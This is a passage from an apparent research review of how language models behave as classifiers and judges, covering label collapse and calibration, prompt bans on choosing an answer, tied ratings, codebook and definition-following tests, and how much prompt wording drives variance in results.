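The results depended heavily on the label words. All five models sorted the reviews reasonably well with "strong" and "weak", but answered "circle" almost every time when the labels were "circle" and "square". Familiar labels could also fail. With "positive" and "negative", after eight examples in alternating order, four of the five models answered "positive" for 88% to 91% of the items. The original LLaDA called every review "rich" when the labels were "rich" and "poor", but it could sort reviews into "strong" and "weak", so a general inability to tell good reviews from bad ones can't explain its constant answer.

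Changing the order of the examples could reverse a near-constant answer. With "ancient" and "modern" as labels and eight examples in alternating order, three models answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time. When Guo and Yuan put all the "ancient" examples first, every model answered "modern" at least 83% of the time.

To see what lay beneath these answers, they recorded the log-odds of the two labels in a single pass through the model. They had suitable records for 86 combinations of model and label pair with eight examples, and 45 of these had collapsed. They then tried several corrections:

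| What the correction subtracts from the log-odds | Collapsed cases rebalanced, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Log-odds for an empty item (contextual calibration) | 16 |
| Log-odds for the same item without any examples | 4 |
| Average log-odds over all the items (batch calibration) | 45 |

Batch calibration also restored accuracy in 36 of the 45 cases, to at least 89% in 25 of them. In the nine cases it did not restore, the centered log-odds held no usable information about the items, although contextual calibration apparently repaired one of the nine.

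Guo and Yuan treat the rebalancing of all 45 cases as evidence of a bias that does not depend on the item. Rebalancing alone is weak evidence, as Model B shows. The 36 cases in which accuracy was also restored are much stronger evidence. Subtracting the same number from every item's log-odds adds no information about any particular review, so the information that separated good reviews from bad ones must already have been in the log-odds, despite the biased answers. In most of the other nine cases, the log-odds contained no such information for any correction to recover.

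Even in those nine cases, the model might be able to judge the items. Its probabilities for one pair of words, after one set of examples, did not depend on the items in a useful way, but it might do well with another pair.

The result held on new material, with a somewhat lower rate of recovery. Guo and Yuan tested three more pairs of labels with equal token counts, such as "new" and "old". Batch calibration rebalanced all 298 collapsed cases and raised accuracy to at least 70% in 207 of them. On news articles with four topic labels, batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed cases and contextual calibration only 49, but Guo and Yuan do not say how often accuracy also recovered.

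Contextual calibration failed so often because an empty item such as "N/A" reproduces only part of the model's preference for one label. In the most severely collapsed cases, calibration never worked when the empty item reproduced less than 55% of the average log-odds for real items. The rest of the preference came from how the model combined the examples with real text, which an empty item does not trigger. Word frequency was not the main cause of the preference. Where one label was much more frequent than the other in ordinary text, models collapsed towards the more frequent label in only 7 of 14 cases.

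In one model, information was lost between the probabilities and the written answer. When the labels were "true" and "false", the instruction-tuned LLaDA wrote "true" for 69% to 99% of the items, depending on the number of alternating examples, but the label with the higher probability in a single pass was correct for 65% to 94% of them. Filling in the answer over several passes apparently created a preference that the first pass did not have. This happened in only one of 2,901 tests with four labels, so it does not seem to be typical of diffusion models.

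The modal share would detect collapse without any probabilities, although Guo and Yuan argue that detecting it requires looking inside the model, because a constant answer scores 50% on a balanced set and looks like ordinary guessing. The log-odds are useful for finding out whether the model still has information about the items when its answer is constant. So far that evidence comes from small models, and half the label pairs have no natural connection with film reviews.

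### A ban on choosing an answer

In the label-collapse study, the words of the answer caused much of the trouble. An instruction about the form of the answer can do the same. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* tested MedGemma, Google's 27-billion-parameter medical model, on identifying nine types of tissue in microscope images of the bowel. One prompt asked for a probability for each type and told the model not to add commentary, reasoning or a chosen answer. Another asked for the same probabilities without this ban.

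On 1,800 validation images, MedGemma's accuracy was 18% with the ban and 38% without it. Guessing would give 11%. The ban lowered accuracy by 19 points on the images for which both prompts produced usable output, and by 19 points again on images from another hospital. With the ban, MedGemma put 81% of its validation predictions in one class and never used two of the nine classes. Without it, the most frequently predicted class received 21%.

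The model and the images were the same, so an inability to recognize the tissue cannot explain the near-constant answers. But replies without the ban were also longer, averaging 480 tokens compared with 86 under it, so the model might have worked out the answer only while writing. A third prompt, which asked only for the three most probable types, makes this less likely. With that prompt, MedGemma reached 39% accuracy in replies of about 37 tokens. The model could therefore identify the tissue about as well without a long analysis, provided it was allowed to put one type first.

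The comparison doesn't show whether the ban hid a judgment that MedGemma had already formed or stopped the model from forming one. Under the ban, MedGemma gave all nine types a probability of zero on a plain gray image, which looks more like a refusal than a hidden judgment. The researchers also can't tell which part of the ban caused the problem, because they removed the bans on commentary, reasoning and a chosen answer together.

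MedGemma scored about 21 points lower on the prompt with the ban than on the request for three types, counting unusable replies as errors, while three general-purpose models from Google and Mistral scored only 2 to 5 points lower. Researchers often add bans like this one to make replies easier for a program to read, so it is worth testing a model with and without the ban before attributing a constant label to a lack of understanding.

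### Tied scores

On a rating scale, near-constant output produces ties. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models score chatbot responses one at a time. They used 5,000 requests, each with one response that GPT-4 preferred and one that it rejected. Several judges gave even the rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10.

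Strict agreement requires the preferred response to get a higher score, while lenient agreement also accepts a tie, so the difference between them is the share of ties. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B had 50% strict agreement and 93% lenient agreement, so it tied 43% of the pairs. On a scale from 1 to 10, it tied 27%.

Girrbach and colleagues tried three ways to get a finer score:

- The probability-weighted score is a weighted average like the one for "zucchini" in the example from Conde and colleagues.
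- The "yes" score is the probability of "yes" when the model has to say whether the response is good.
- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict quality from the numbers inside the model, at the point where it is about to answer.

The table shows how often each method scored the better response higher, averaged over ten collections of response pairs. Ties between written scores were broken at random.

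| Judge | Written score, 1 to 10 | Probability-weighted | "Yes" score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

For Llama and Phi-4, the probabilities behind tied scores clearly contained some information about quality, though how much depends on the material. On responses from the same source as the 5,000 pairs, probability weighting raised Llama's accuracy by only two points. If all of that gain came from the 27% of pairs that Llama had tied, the better response received the higher weighted score in roughly 57% of them, not far above chance. On another collection, RewardBench-2, the gain was 13 points.

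The probability readouts also failed badly for some judges. Prometheus, a model trained specially for judging, did not follow a request to reply with only a number or "yes", so there was no meaningful probability to read. Girrbach and colleagues attribute Qwen3's poor weighted scores to badly calibrated probabilities. A flat or useless probability score does not show that a model has no information, because other readouts worked well for the same model.

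The finer scores produced by probability weighting did little to improve agreement with human and GPT-4 ratings on a five-point scale. Llama's written scores had an average correlation of 0.61 with those ratings, and its weighted scores had 0.60. Probability weighting is mainly useful for deciding which of two similar items is better.

A model's probabilities can also help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when its stated confidence does not. On the validation images in the medical study, stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 50% of the time, which is chance. With the prompt for three types, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability across possible first tokens of its answer distinguished correct from wrong answers 72% of the time.

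Probes require more caution because they are trained on labeled data, so a probe may learn to do the task itself instead of revealing a judgment the model has made. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, demonstrate the problem with Llama 3 8B on puzzles where it tends to write a common answer instead of the right one. In one case, it correctly decoded the letters of "infidel" one by one and then wrote "infield". When asked to count letters, it strongly favored multiples of ten and never gave most other numbers.

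A probe found the right answers with high accuracy when the puzzles were split randomly into training and test sets. When none of the test answers had appeared in training, its accuracy fell close to zero. The researchers therefore fine-tuned part of the model, again with no overlap between training and test answers. This greatly improved performance on the puzzles where common answers had misled the model, but helped much less with multiplication, where they had not. The researchers conclude that the model already computed what it needed for the puzzles.

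That safeguard is not available for a task with two labels, since both have to appear in training. Researchers can instead train a probe on one kind of material and test it on another. Girrbach and colleagues did something similar, training probes on one set of preferences, or on responses by strong and weak models, and found that they still worked on other collections. This shows that a simple classifier can extract information about quality from the model's internal state, but not that the model would use that information in a score.

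### Fractional scores and averages

Researchers can sometimes recover differences between items without using probabilities, by letting the model give finer-grained answers. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tests this on 2,780 articles in health and life sciences. Models scored each article's quality from 1 to 4 from its title and abstract, and the researchers compared these scores with one expert's. In a typical run with whole-number scores, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave 2,643 of the articles (95%) a 3.

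| Scores that the prompt allowed | Most frequent score in one run | Correlation with the expert's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 3, for 95% of articles | 0.35 |
| Half points as well | 3, for 58% of articles | 0.36 |
| Any value in between | 2.7, for 30% of articles | 0.38 |

Allowing fractions spread the scores out much more widely but improved the ranking only slightly, partly because the correlations use an average of ten runs per article, which already turns some whole-number scores into fractions. The extra spread also contained a good deal of noise. When Gemma received the same prompt again, its score changed for 29% of articles if any value was allowed, compared with 3% if only whole numbers were. A wide range of scores therefore does not prove that a model has found more differences between the items. With a small OpenAI model, prompts that allowed fractions produced worse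 rankings than those that didn't.

Averaging over different wordings was more dependable. The researchers wrote 58 prompts for the same task, some of which allowed fractions, and compared the typical correlation for one prompt with the correlation for the average of all 58 scores:

| Model and readout | One prompt, on average | All 58 prompts averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Small OpenAI model, written score | 0.40 | 0.52 |
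| Small OpenAI model, probability-weighted | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout, written score | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 32B, written score | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B, written score | 0.22 | 0.42 |

For the OpenAI model, averaging the written scores did as well as averaging the probability-weighted ones. If a model gives nearly every article a 3, the few prompts under which an article gets a 2 or a 4 are informative, and the average reflects them. But averaging takes 58 calls per article, while a single call gives a probability-weighted score that is nearly as good.

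### When a provider returns only the answer

Batch calibration and probability-weighted scores both need the model's probability for each answer, which some providers do not return. A researcher can estimate these probabilities by running the same prompt repeatedly at temperature 1, where the model gives each answer about as often as its probability implies.

The number of calls needed to tell reviews apart depends on the strength of the label prior. Model A from the beginning of this section would call the first review "negative" in 11% of calls and the last one in 1.8%, so 100 calls for each would usually reveal a difference. The two middle reviews, at 5.2% and 3.2%, would take about 800 calls each to tell apart with reasonable confidence. If the label prior were 10 instead of 3, a review with no evidence either way would get a "negative" about once in 22,000 calls.

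Changing the question is often an easier way to check whether the model can extract information about the items. A researcher can use other label words, allow fractional scores, remove a ban on reasoning or ask which of two items deserves the higher score. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues found that adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt greatly improved Llama 3's answers to some of their puzzles. If any such change produces answers that match the items, the model could extract the information, and its constant answers understated its ability.

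If every change fails to reveal information about the items, it remains unknown whether any survives, because a strong label prior and a complete lack of information produce the same constant answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 5's near-constant labels for fake news do not show whether its probabilities differed between claims that fitted a definition and claims that didn't.

Probabilities might not settle the question even if they were available, because many current models reason at length before they answer. The reasoning may reach a verdict before the model writes its label, and the probability of that label would then be close to 100%, however uncertain the earlier reasoning was. A researcher would instead have to compare several complete runs, including the reasoning.

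Someone who needs usable labels may not need to settle this question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) scores each model by the lower of its accuracies on questions whose right answer is "yes" and those whose right answer is "no". A model that always answers "yes" scores 0. OpenAI's davinci3, which accepted 84% of ungrammatical sentences, would score 16%, even though its sentence probabilities nearly always gave the right answer on the same material.

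## Whether models respond when the meaning of the instruction changes

A model may have plenty of information about the items and still sort them by the wrong rule. Researchers have tested for this by changing the definitions, labels or wording in a prompt.

### Codebooks with altered labels and rules

Social scientists write codebooks, which define each category and give rules for borderline cases. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) devised seven tests of whether a model follows a codebook. They used a codebook that sorts political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories, such as "riot" and "assassination". They ran the first four tests on four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the other three on two of those models.

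| What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Answer only with labels from the codebook | Three of four models did well |
| Name the category for a definition copied from the codebook | Three of four did well |
| Label an example copied from the codebook | Three of four did well |
| Keep its labels when the categories appear in a different order | All four changed some labels |
| Apply an added exclusion rule only where it is relevant | Both models did poorly |
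| Classify texts when the labels are names like "LABEL_1" | Both did worse than with the real labels |
| Follow the definitions after the researchers swap the labels | Both did worse than with the real labels |

For the exclusion test, Halterman and Keith added a note that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant. They also added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the documents. A model should reject the usual label only when both the note and the sentence are present. It passed only if it answered correctly in all four combinations of the note and the sentence being present or absent.

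The tests that most models passed require only finding a matching passage in the prompt. Models could evidently find a definition without reliably applying it. For example, Mistral-7B gave a welfare label to a sentence about funding education, although the codebook entry for that label explicitly excludes education. After the researchers removed the clarifications and examples, Mistral did better with label names alone than with names and definitions.

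Even a person told to write "riot" for every assassination would probably make some mistakes, so it is useful to know what models answer when they get a swapped label wrong. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, attached every definition to a different label and counted how often the answer matched the new definition and how often it matched the original label. They used the codebook for Pakistan and two others, for American protests and for statements in party manifestos.

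| Material | Mistral-7B, new definition | Mistral-7B, original label | Llama 3.3 70B, new definition | Llama 3.3 70B, original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 11% | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Political violence | 13% | 21% | 25% | 45% |
| Party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 0% | 50% |

Both models kept to the original label more often than they followed the new definition. The remaining answers, including about two thirds of Mistral's answers on political violence, matched neither. Llama's figures are less precise because they come from one rearrangement and 200 documents, while Mistral's are averages over ten rearrangements on 1,000 documents per codebook.

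Halterman and Keith had recommended fine-tuning as a remedy because it raised Mistral's F1 score on the political violence reports from 0.53 to 0.82. Mishra and colleagues repeated their test after fine-tuning two models on human-labeled texts from three codebooks. Agreement with the original labels rose in all six cases, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Agreement with the new definitions rose reliably in only one case, by 2 points, and fell in two. The models became better at reproducing the human coders' labels, but generally not at following the codebook. A researcher who fine-tunes a model and later revises a definition may keep getting labels based on the old one.

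Solved examples had much more influence than definitions. When the examples in the prompt kept their original labels, Mistral's F1 score against the new definitions was about 0.02. When the researchers relabeled the same examples to match those definitions, the score rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. Mistral could therefore use the new labels, although this does not show that it applied the definitions. On two of the tasks with the original codebooks, taking the most common label among the retrieved examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that the examples gave Mistral.

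### Errors that better instructions do not correct

Toxicity is a good test case because datasets define it differently. One may count only attacks on people's race, religion or gender, while another counts any disruptive behavior in an online game. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models label comments from five such datasets. The models included Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, all now old.

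The researchers first gave each model only the name of the category. They then added the dataset's definition, solved examples or both, or gave the model a definition from a different dataset. These changes corrected only 34.8% of the original errors. The changes corrected about 52% of errors made with a stated confidence of 60% to 70%, but only 21% of those made with a stated confidence above 90%. In a separate test, the researchers added examples, then the correct definition, then a request to reconsider. After all three steps, the models had corrected 18.7% of their errors.

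The 34.8% figure pools all the prompts, including those with the wrong definition, which a model should not use to correct its errors. The results for the correct definition allow a fairer estimate. It changed 11.3% of the labels and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Each comment could receive only two labels, so every change either corrected an error or created one:

> corrected − newly wrong = 1.7% of comments
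>
> corrected + newly wrong = 11.3% of comments

The correct definition therefore fixed errors on about 6.5% of the comments, which was about a third of all the errors, but it introduced new errors on 4.8%.

The models did respond to the meaning of the wrong definitions, as this selection shows:

| Definition in the prompt | Labels changed | Too many or too few positive labels | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
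|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 11.3% | Reference | 82.0% | 88.1% |
| Hate speech on Twitter (narrow) | 23.1% | 12.1 points too few | 78.5% | 88.1% |
| Hate speech on Fox News (narrow) | 17.5% | 7.2 points too few | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| General toxicity (broad) | 9.2% | 8.8 points too many | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| Toxicity in gaming (broad) | 13.3% | 13.1 points too many | 76.4% | 88.5% |

Models labeled fewer comments as toxic when given narrow definitions and more when given broad ones. A plausible explanation for both results is that a definition moves the cut-off between toxic and harmless. That would change the labels of borderline comments but leave most confident judgments unchanged, including the wrong ones. Stated confidence hardly changed, so researchers can't use it to detect a wrong definition in the prompt.

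Some of the persistent errors may be mistakes in each dataset's human labels, which Casanova and colleagues scored models against, since human coders do not always follow their own definition. But a model's own notion of toxicity also seems to affect its labels. The researchers asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic. Within a dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the dataset's definition tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41. The correlation was still positive when the prompt contained the definition.

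### Competing definitions in newer models

The best evidence on recent models comes from Mamaev and colleagues, who compared competing definitions of the same concept. Because the concept stayed the same, models did not have to use a label against its ordinary meaning, such as calling a riot an assassination. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of labels that changed when the definition changed, followed by the percentage that changed when only its wording did.

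| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |

In every cell, changing the definition had more effect than rewording it. No model labeled more than 3.3% of the texts as hate speech under any definition, so few labels could differ between definitions. The small numbers for hate speech are therefore not evidence that the models ignored those definitions.

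Two of the comparisons allow a check on whether the changed labels were correct. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records American protests, stopped counting labor strikes and strikers' pickets in the 2024 edition of its codebook. Models that followed the revision should move texts out of the protest category and hardly ever into it. Gemma moved 264 texts from "protest" to "not a protest" and 10 the other way. Qwen moved 284 and 8, and Sonnet moved 309 and 14. For a text about a picket by dozens of nurses, all three models correctly changed the label to "not a protest" and cited the new exclusion.

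The other check uses two definitions of assassination that differ only in whether the victim has to die. Any text that fits the stricter definition must also fit the looser one. Of the texts that the models accepted under the stricter definition, they also accepted 90% to 96% under the looser one.

Mamaev and colleagues also showed the models definitions without any text to label and asked what the rules required. On protest and assassination, each model answered 48 or 49 of 50 questions correctly, even though the models did not always apply the rules consistently when labeling text.

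Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording was inconsistency between runs of the same prompt. When the researchers repeated identical prompts for Sonnet on a small sample, 5.0% of the protest labels and 12.2% of the assassination labels changed. Rewording the definition of assassination therefore had no visible effect beyond that of rerunning the same prompt. On fake news, 22.2% of Sonnet's labels appeared to change with the wording. Sonnet had received the texts in twelve batches of up to 50, and all the changes came from four batches in which it had given every text the same label. When the researchers reran one of these batches with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed.

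These models respond to meaning much more clearly than the older ones did in the tests with rearranged labels. But part of the difference comes from the tests, because competing definitions of a protest do not require a model to use a word in an unfamiliar sense. Neither Halterman and Keith nor Mishra and colleagues tested a model released in 2026.

### When rigid scoring creates sensitivity to wording

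Concern about wording grew after Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that changes in formatting alone, such as different capitals, spaces and separators, could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *JudgeSense* and other recent papers still cite this figure.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that many such swings come from how researchers score the answers. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates. For multiple-choice questions, the usual scoring method compared the probabilities of the answer options. In the alternative, the model wrote a reply and another model judged whether it matched the correct answer.

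On a set of science questions, Google's Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% with the usual scoring method, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points, but it fell to 0.5 points when a model judged the written replies. Average accuracy was then about 90%, so Gemma could answer most of the questions correctly whichever template was used. Using a model as the judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of four open-weight models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the scoring program recognized equivalent expressions, accuracy was already stable across templates without a model judge.

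But accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. Human graders checked the replies to 50 questions from each of six collections. On 27% of these questions, the answer was correct under some templates and wrong under others, and the figure was 48% on a collection of graduate-level science questions. Such changes affect any researcher who uses the individual labels as data.

### How much of the variance comes from the prompt

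Three studies from 2026 estimate the share of variance that comes from the prompt, with results ranging from less than 1% to more than half:

- Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered questions from standard tests.
- Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, varied the prompt for marking undergraduate essays.
- Messing, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used several wordings for safety ratings and multiple-choice questions.

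The estimates differ so much because the studies changed different things and divided up different kinds of variance:

| What the researchers changed | Variance they divided up | Share from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing, added text and paraphrases | Whether each answer is correct | About half for most open-weight models, over 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Rubric, information about marks and scoring method | Size of the error under each of 27 prompts | 35% to 57% from the factors with a clear effect |
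| The same | Marks for individual essays | 0.4% to 2.0% |
| Wording of the safety instruction | Average safety rating | Under 0.5%, plus 12.4% from wording that affects judges differently |
| Wording of the multiple-choice instruction | Average accuracy | 2.7% |

Romanou and colleagues scored each answer as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If a model answers a question correctly under a share *p* of the prompts, the variance for that question is *p* × (1 − *p*). The average of these values across questions is the part of the total variance that comes from the prompt, and the variance of *p* between questions is the part that comes from their difficulty.

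Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly under all ten prompts and the other 10 under none. Its prompt share is 0. A second model gets each question wrong under exactly one of the ten prompts, with 10 questions wrong under each prompt. Its prompt share is 100%, yet both models score 90% under every prompt. A large share therefore shows that the prompt affects which questions a model gets right, but overall accuracy may barely change.

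The *Brittlebench* shares are also upper limits for the effect of the prompt, because the researchers ran each prompt once and could not separate its effect from random variation. The shares are weak evidence about instructions in particular, because the alterations also affected the questions. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst typo or similar change to individual words lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points over six tests, but the worst paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4 points. For GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, the figures were 9.3 and 5.7 points. When Claude reasoned step by step, the average loss from some of the most damaging changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

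Corsi and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 153 psychology essays from three British universities. They varied the prompts in three ways: the level of rubric detail, the level of information about how marks are usually distributed, and the scoring method. Each had three options, which made 27 prompts per model and 81 conditions in total. For Gemini, rubric detail accounted for 57% of the variance in error between prompts. For GPT, the scoring method accounted for 35%. For Claude, the scoring method accounted for 32% and the information about marks for 24%. These estimates are rough because there were only 27 prompts per model, and the interval around Gemini's 57% runs from 29% to 78%.

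These shares are compatible with the much smaller shares for individual marks. Each prompt's error is calculated over the whole set of essays, so differences between good and bad essays do not add to the variance between prompts. Those differences are the largest source of variance in the individual marks.

A detailed rubric gives a marker new information that a good marker should use, so the essay results aren't evidence of oversensitivity to wording either. At one university, the typical error was 5.8 points on a percentage scale in the best condition and 10.9 in the worst, while giving every essay the average mark would have produced an error of 7.0. But the best condition used Gemini and the worst used Claude, so the gap reflects the choice of model as well as the prompt. The scores in the worst condition may still have contained information about the essays, since harsh marking alone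 can make the error larger than that of a constant mark.

Messing's study comes closest to isolating the effect of wording. Three judge models rated whether chatbots' responses to hazardous requests were safe. Wording alone explained less than 0.5% of the variance in the average rating, while differences between judges explained 43.8%. Another 12.4% came from judges reacting differently to the same rewording, which could make one judge stricter and another more lenient. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A fifth version omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off for length. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%, which supports the argument that rigid scoring can create much of the apparent sensitivity.

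### Whether newer judges are steadier

Rigid scoring is a less likely explanation when the model has to reply with one of a few fixed labels, as in *JudgeSense*. As a baseline, the benchmark also repeats each instruction unchanged. Compared with that baseline, rewording reduced the judges' agreement with themselves by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points on three tasks that required a choice between two answers. On the fourth, rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, it reduced agreement by 18 points. The averages leave out judges that were too inconsistent on repeated prompts. The table gives results for coherence:

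| Judge | Agreement, same instruction | Agreement, reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 74% |
| Kimi K3 | 90% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90% | 84% |

Some newer judges are much steadier, but not all are. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost only 6 points, while Claude Opus 4.7 lost 18, and Llama 4 Scout lost more than the older Llama 3.3 70B. When judging whether a statement is factually correct, Claude lost only 3 points and Gemini less than 2, so a judge that is steady on one task may be much less steady on another.

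A rating scale offers more ways to disagree, since moving from 3 to 4 counts as a different answer. But coherence still showed the largest effect when the researchers reduced its scale to two categories. They did not have independent readers check that the reworded instructions meant the same thing. Some of the changes in rating may therefore be justified, because two descriptions of coherence might reasonably suggest slightly different standards for a 4.

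### Too sensitive to wording and not sensitive enough to meaning

The same model can ignore a change in an instruction's meaning and still change its answers when only the wording changes. When Mishra and colleagues rearranged the definitions for party manifestos, Llama 3.3 70B never followed the new ones. In *JudgeSense*, the same model changed 23% of its coherence ratings when the instruction was merely reworded. These were different tasks, but both faults could occur on the same task.

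To see how, suppose that a model decides whether a nurses' picket is a protest by adding three influences on the log-odds of "protest":

> log-odds = the model's own notion + the definition + the wording

Suppose a model adds up a score for whether a picket is a protest. Its own notion of a protest contributes 2, because pickets usually count as protests in its training texts. A definition that includes pickets adds 1, and one that excludes them subtracts 1. The wording adds a random amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

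| | Definition includes pickets | Definition excludes pickets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Protest | Not a protest |
| Average log-odds | 3 | 1 |
| Chance of "protest" with one wording | 93% | 69% |
| Chance of "protest" after averaging 16 wordings | Over 99% | 98% |

Under the definition that excludes pickets, two randomly chosen wordings give different labels 43% of the time, so the model is very sensitive to wording. It still responds too little to the definition's meaning, because the definition does not sufficiently override the model's existing concept of a protest.

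Averaging the log-odds over 16 wordings reduces the standard deviation of the wording effect from 2 to 0.5, because random effects partly cancel out. The labels become much steadier, but the influence of the definition stays the same, because all 16 wordings express the same definition. The probability of the wrong label therefore rises from 69% to 98%. The two definitions also produce nearly identical labels, even though the definition has some effect on the model's log-odds.

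If the definition that excludes pickets subtracted 4 from the log-odds instead of 1, the average log-odds would be −2. One wording would then give the right label 84% of the time, and averaging over 16 wordings would give it almost always. Averaging over paraphrases therefore helps only if the model gives the definition enough weight. To find out whether it does, a researcher has to change the definition and check the texts whose correct label changes, such as reports of pickets.

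## Whether variation across items shows understanding

If a model gives nearly the same score to items that are known to differ, that is some evidence that it hasn't understood the task. By the rules of probability, varied scores must then be some evidence that it has. But one kind of evidence can be much stronger than the other. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 1,000 raters score such a set of items and half of them understand the task:

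| | Varied scores | Nearly constant scores |
|---|---|---|
| Raters that understand the task | 490 | 10 |
| Raters that do not | 350 | 150 |

Only 10 of the 160 raters with nearly constant scores (6%) understand the task, compared with 490 of the 840 with varied scores (58%). That 58% is barely more than the 50% we started with. Varied scores are weak evidence of understanding here because most of the raters that don't understand the task also produce them. A model's scores can vary with a text's length, topic or tone, regardless of what the instruction asks it to rate.

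### A game in which the best answer can be calculated

Huynh tested how much a model's responsiveness to the items reveals about its performance. The test is based on the board game *Deception: Murder in Hong Kong*. The model sees two lists of ten objects and is told which object from each list belongs to a secret pair. It has to help another person find the pair by sending just one description from a fixed menu. In one item, the pair is a grapefruit and a faucet, and the menu has six sizes, ranging from a grain of sand to an aircraft carrier.

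Huynh took the objects' sizes from human ratings and calculated how well each description fits each object. The fit is 1 if the object's size is within the description's range and shrinks exponentially with distance from that range. A pair's fit is the lower of its two objects' fits. For the grapefruit and faucet, "about the size of a football" has a fit of 1.00 and "about the size of a chicken egg" has a fit of 0.58.

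A sender who wants the most accurate description should therefore choose the football. But 468 of the 1,118 objects in the study's vocabulary are about that size, compared with 231 for the egg, so the football rules out fewer pairs. For a listener who takes the description at face value:

> probability of the right pair = fit to the right pair / sum of the fits to all 100 pairs

Suppose the football's fits add up to 50 over the 100 pairs and the egg's add up to 20. The football then gives the right pair a probability of 1.00 / 50 = 2.0%, and the egg gives it 0.58 / 20 = 2.9%. A sender who wants the listener to find the right pair should choose the egg.

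Huynh scored each choice by this probability, rescaled so that the worst description for an item scores 0 and the best scores 1. On the 125 size items where the two strategies disagree, a sender who always picks the most informative description scores 1.000, one who always picks the best-fitting description averages 0.691, and one who picks at random averages 0.459. These figures can be calculated exactly, so a model's score can be compared with them without anyone judging its answers.

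The study tested seven open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Huynh took each answer from the probabilities of the descriptions and used three rules to correct for differences in their length or general likelihood, which made 21 combinations of model and rule. In all 21, the model agreed with itself across two orderings of the menu more often than its answer preferences alone would produce. In eight of them, however, its score was not reliably different from that of random choice. The table shows the results under the rule that Huynh had chosen in advance as the main one:

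| Model | Self-agreement above the marginal null | Score | Reliably above random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 26.0 points | 0.670 | Yes |
| Qwen3 8B, not instruction-tuned | 15.4 points | 0.503 | No |
| OLMo 2 7B | 14.6 points | 0.472 | No |
| Qwen3 1.7B, not instruction-tuned | 9.7 points | 0.463 | No |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.0 points | 0.561 | Yes |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.0 points | 0.543 | Yes |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 4.8 points | 0.498 | No |

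Three of the four models whose answers varied most across items scored no better than chance could explain, while two whose answers varied less did better. A simple comparison of word meanings, with no language model choosing the answer, scored 0.640, higher than most of the 21 combinations.

Five combinations described the pair less accurately than random choice. On a scale where the best-fitting description scores 1, random choice averages 0.399, and these five scored between 0.179 and 0.389. The highest is practically level with random choice, but the other four are well below it. Huynh could not identify what the models were responding to, but ruled out a general preference for one description or one position in the menu. The models' scores also did not depend clearly on how much accuracy a sender had to give up to be informative.

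Across the 21 combinations, responsiveness to the items and distance from the random score correlated at 0.30. This estimate is rough. A standard 95% interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.65, but it assumes the combinations are independent, and they are not because each model appears three times. The individual cases are better evidence that a model can respond to the items without doing the task well, although their scores have margins of error of about 0.06, so some of these models may be slightly better than random.

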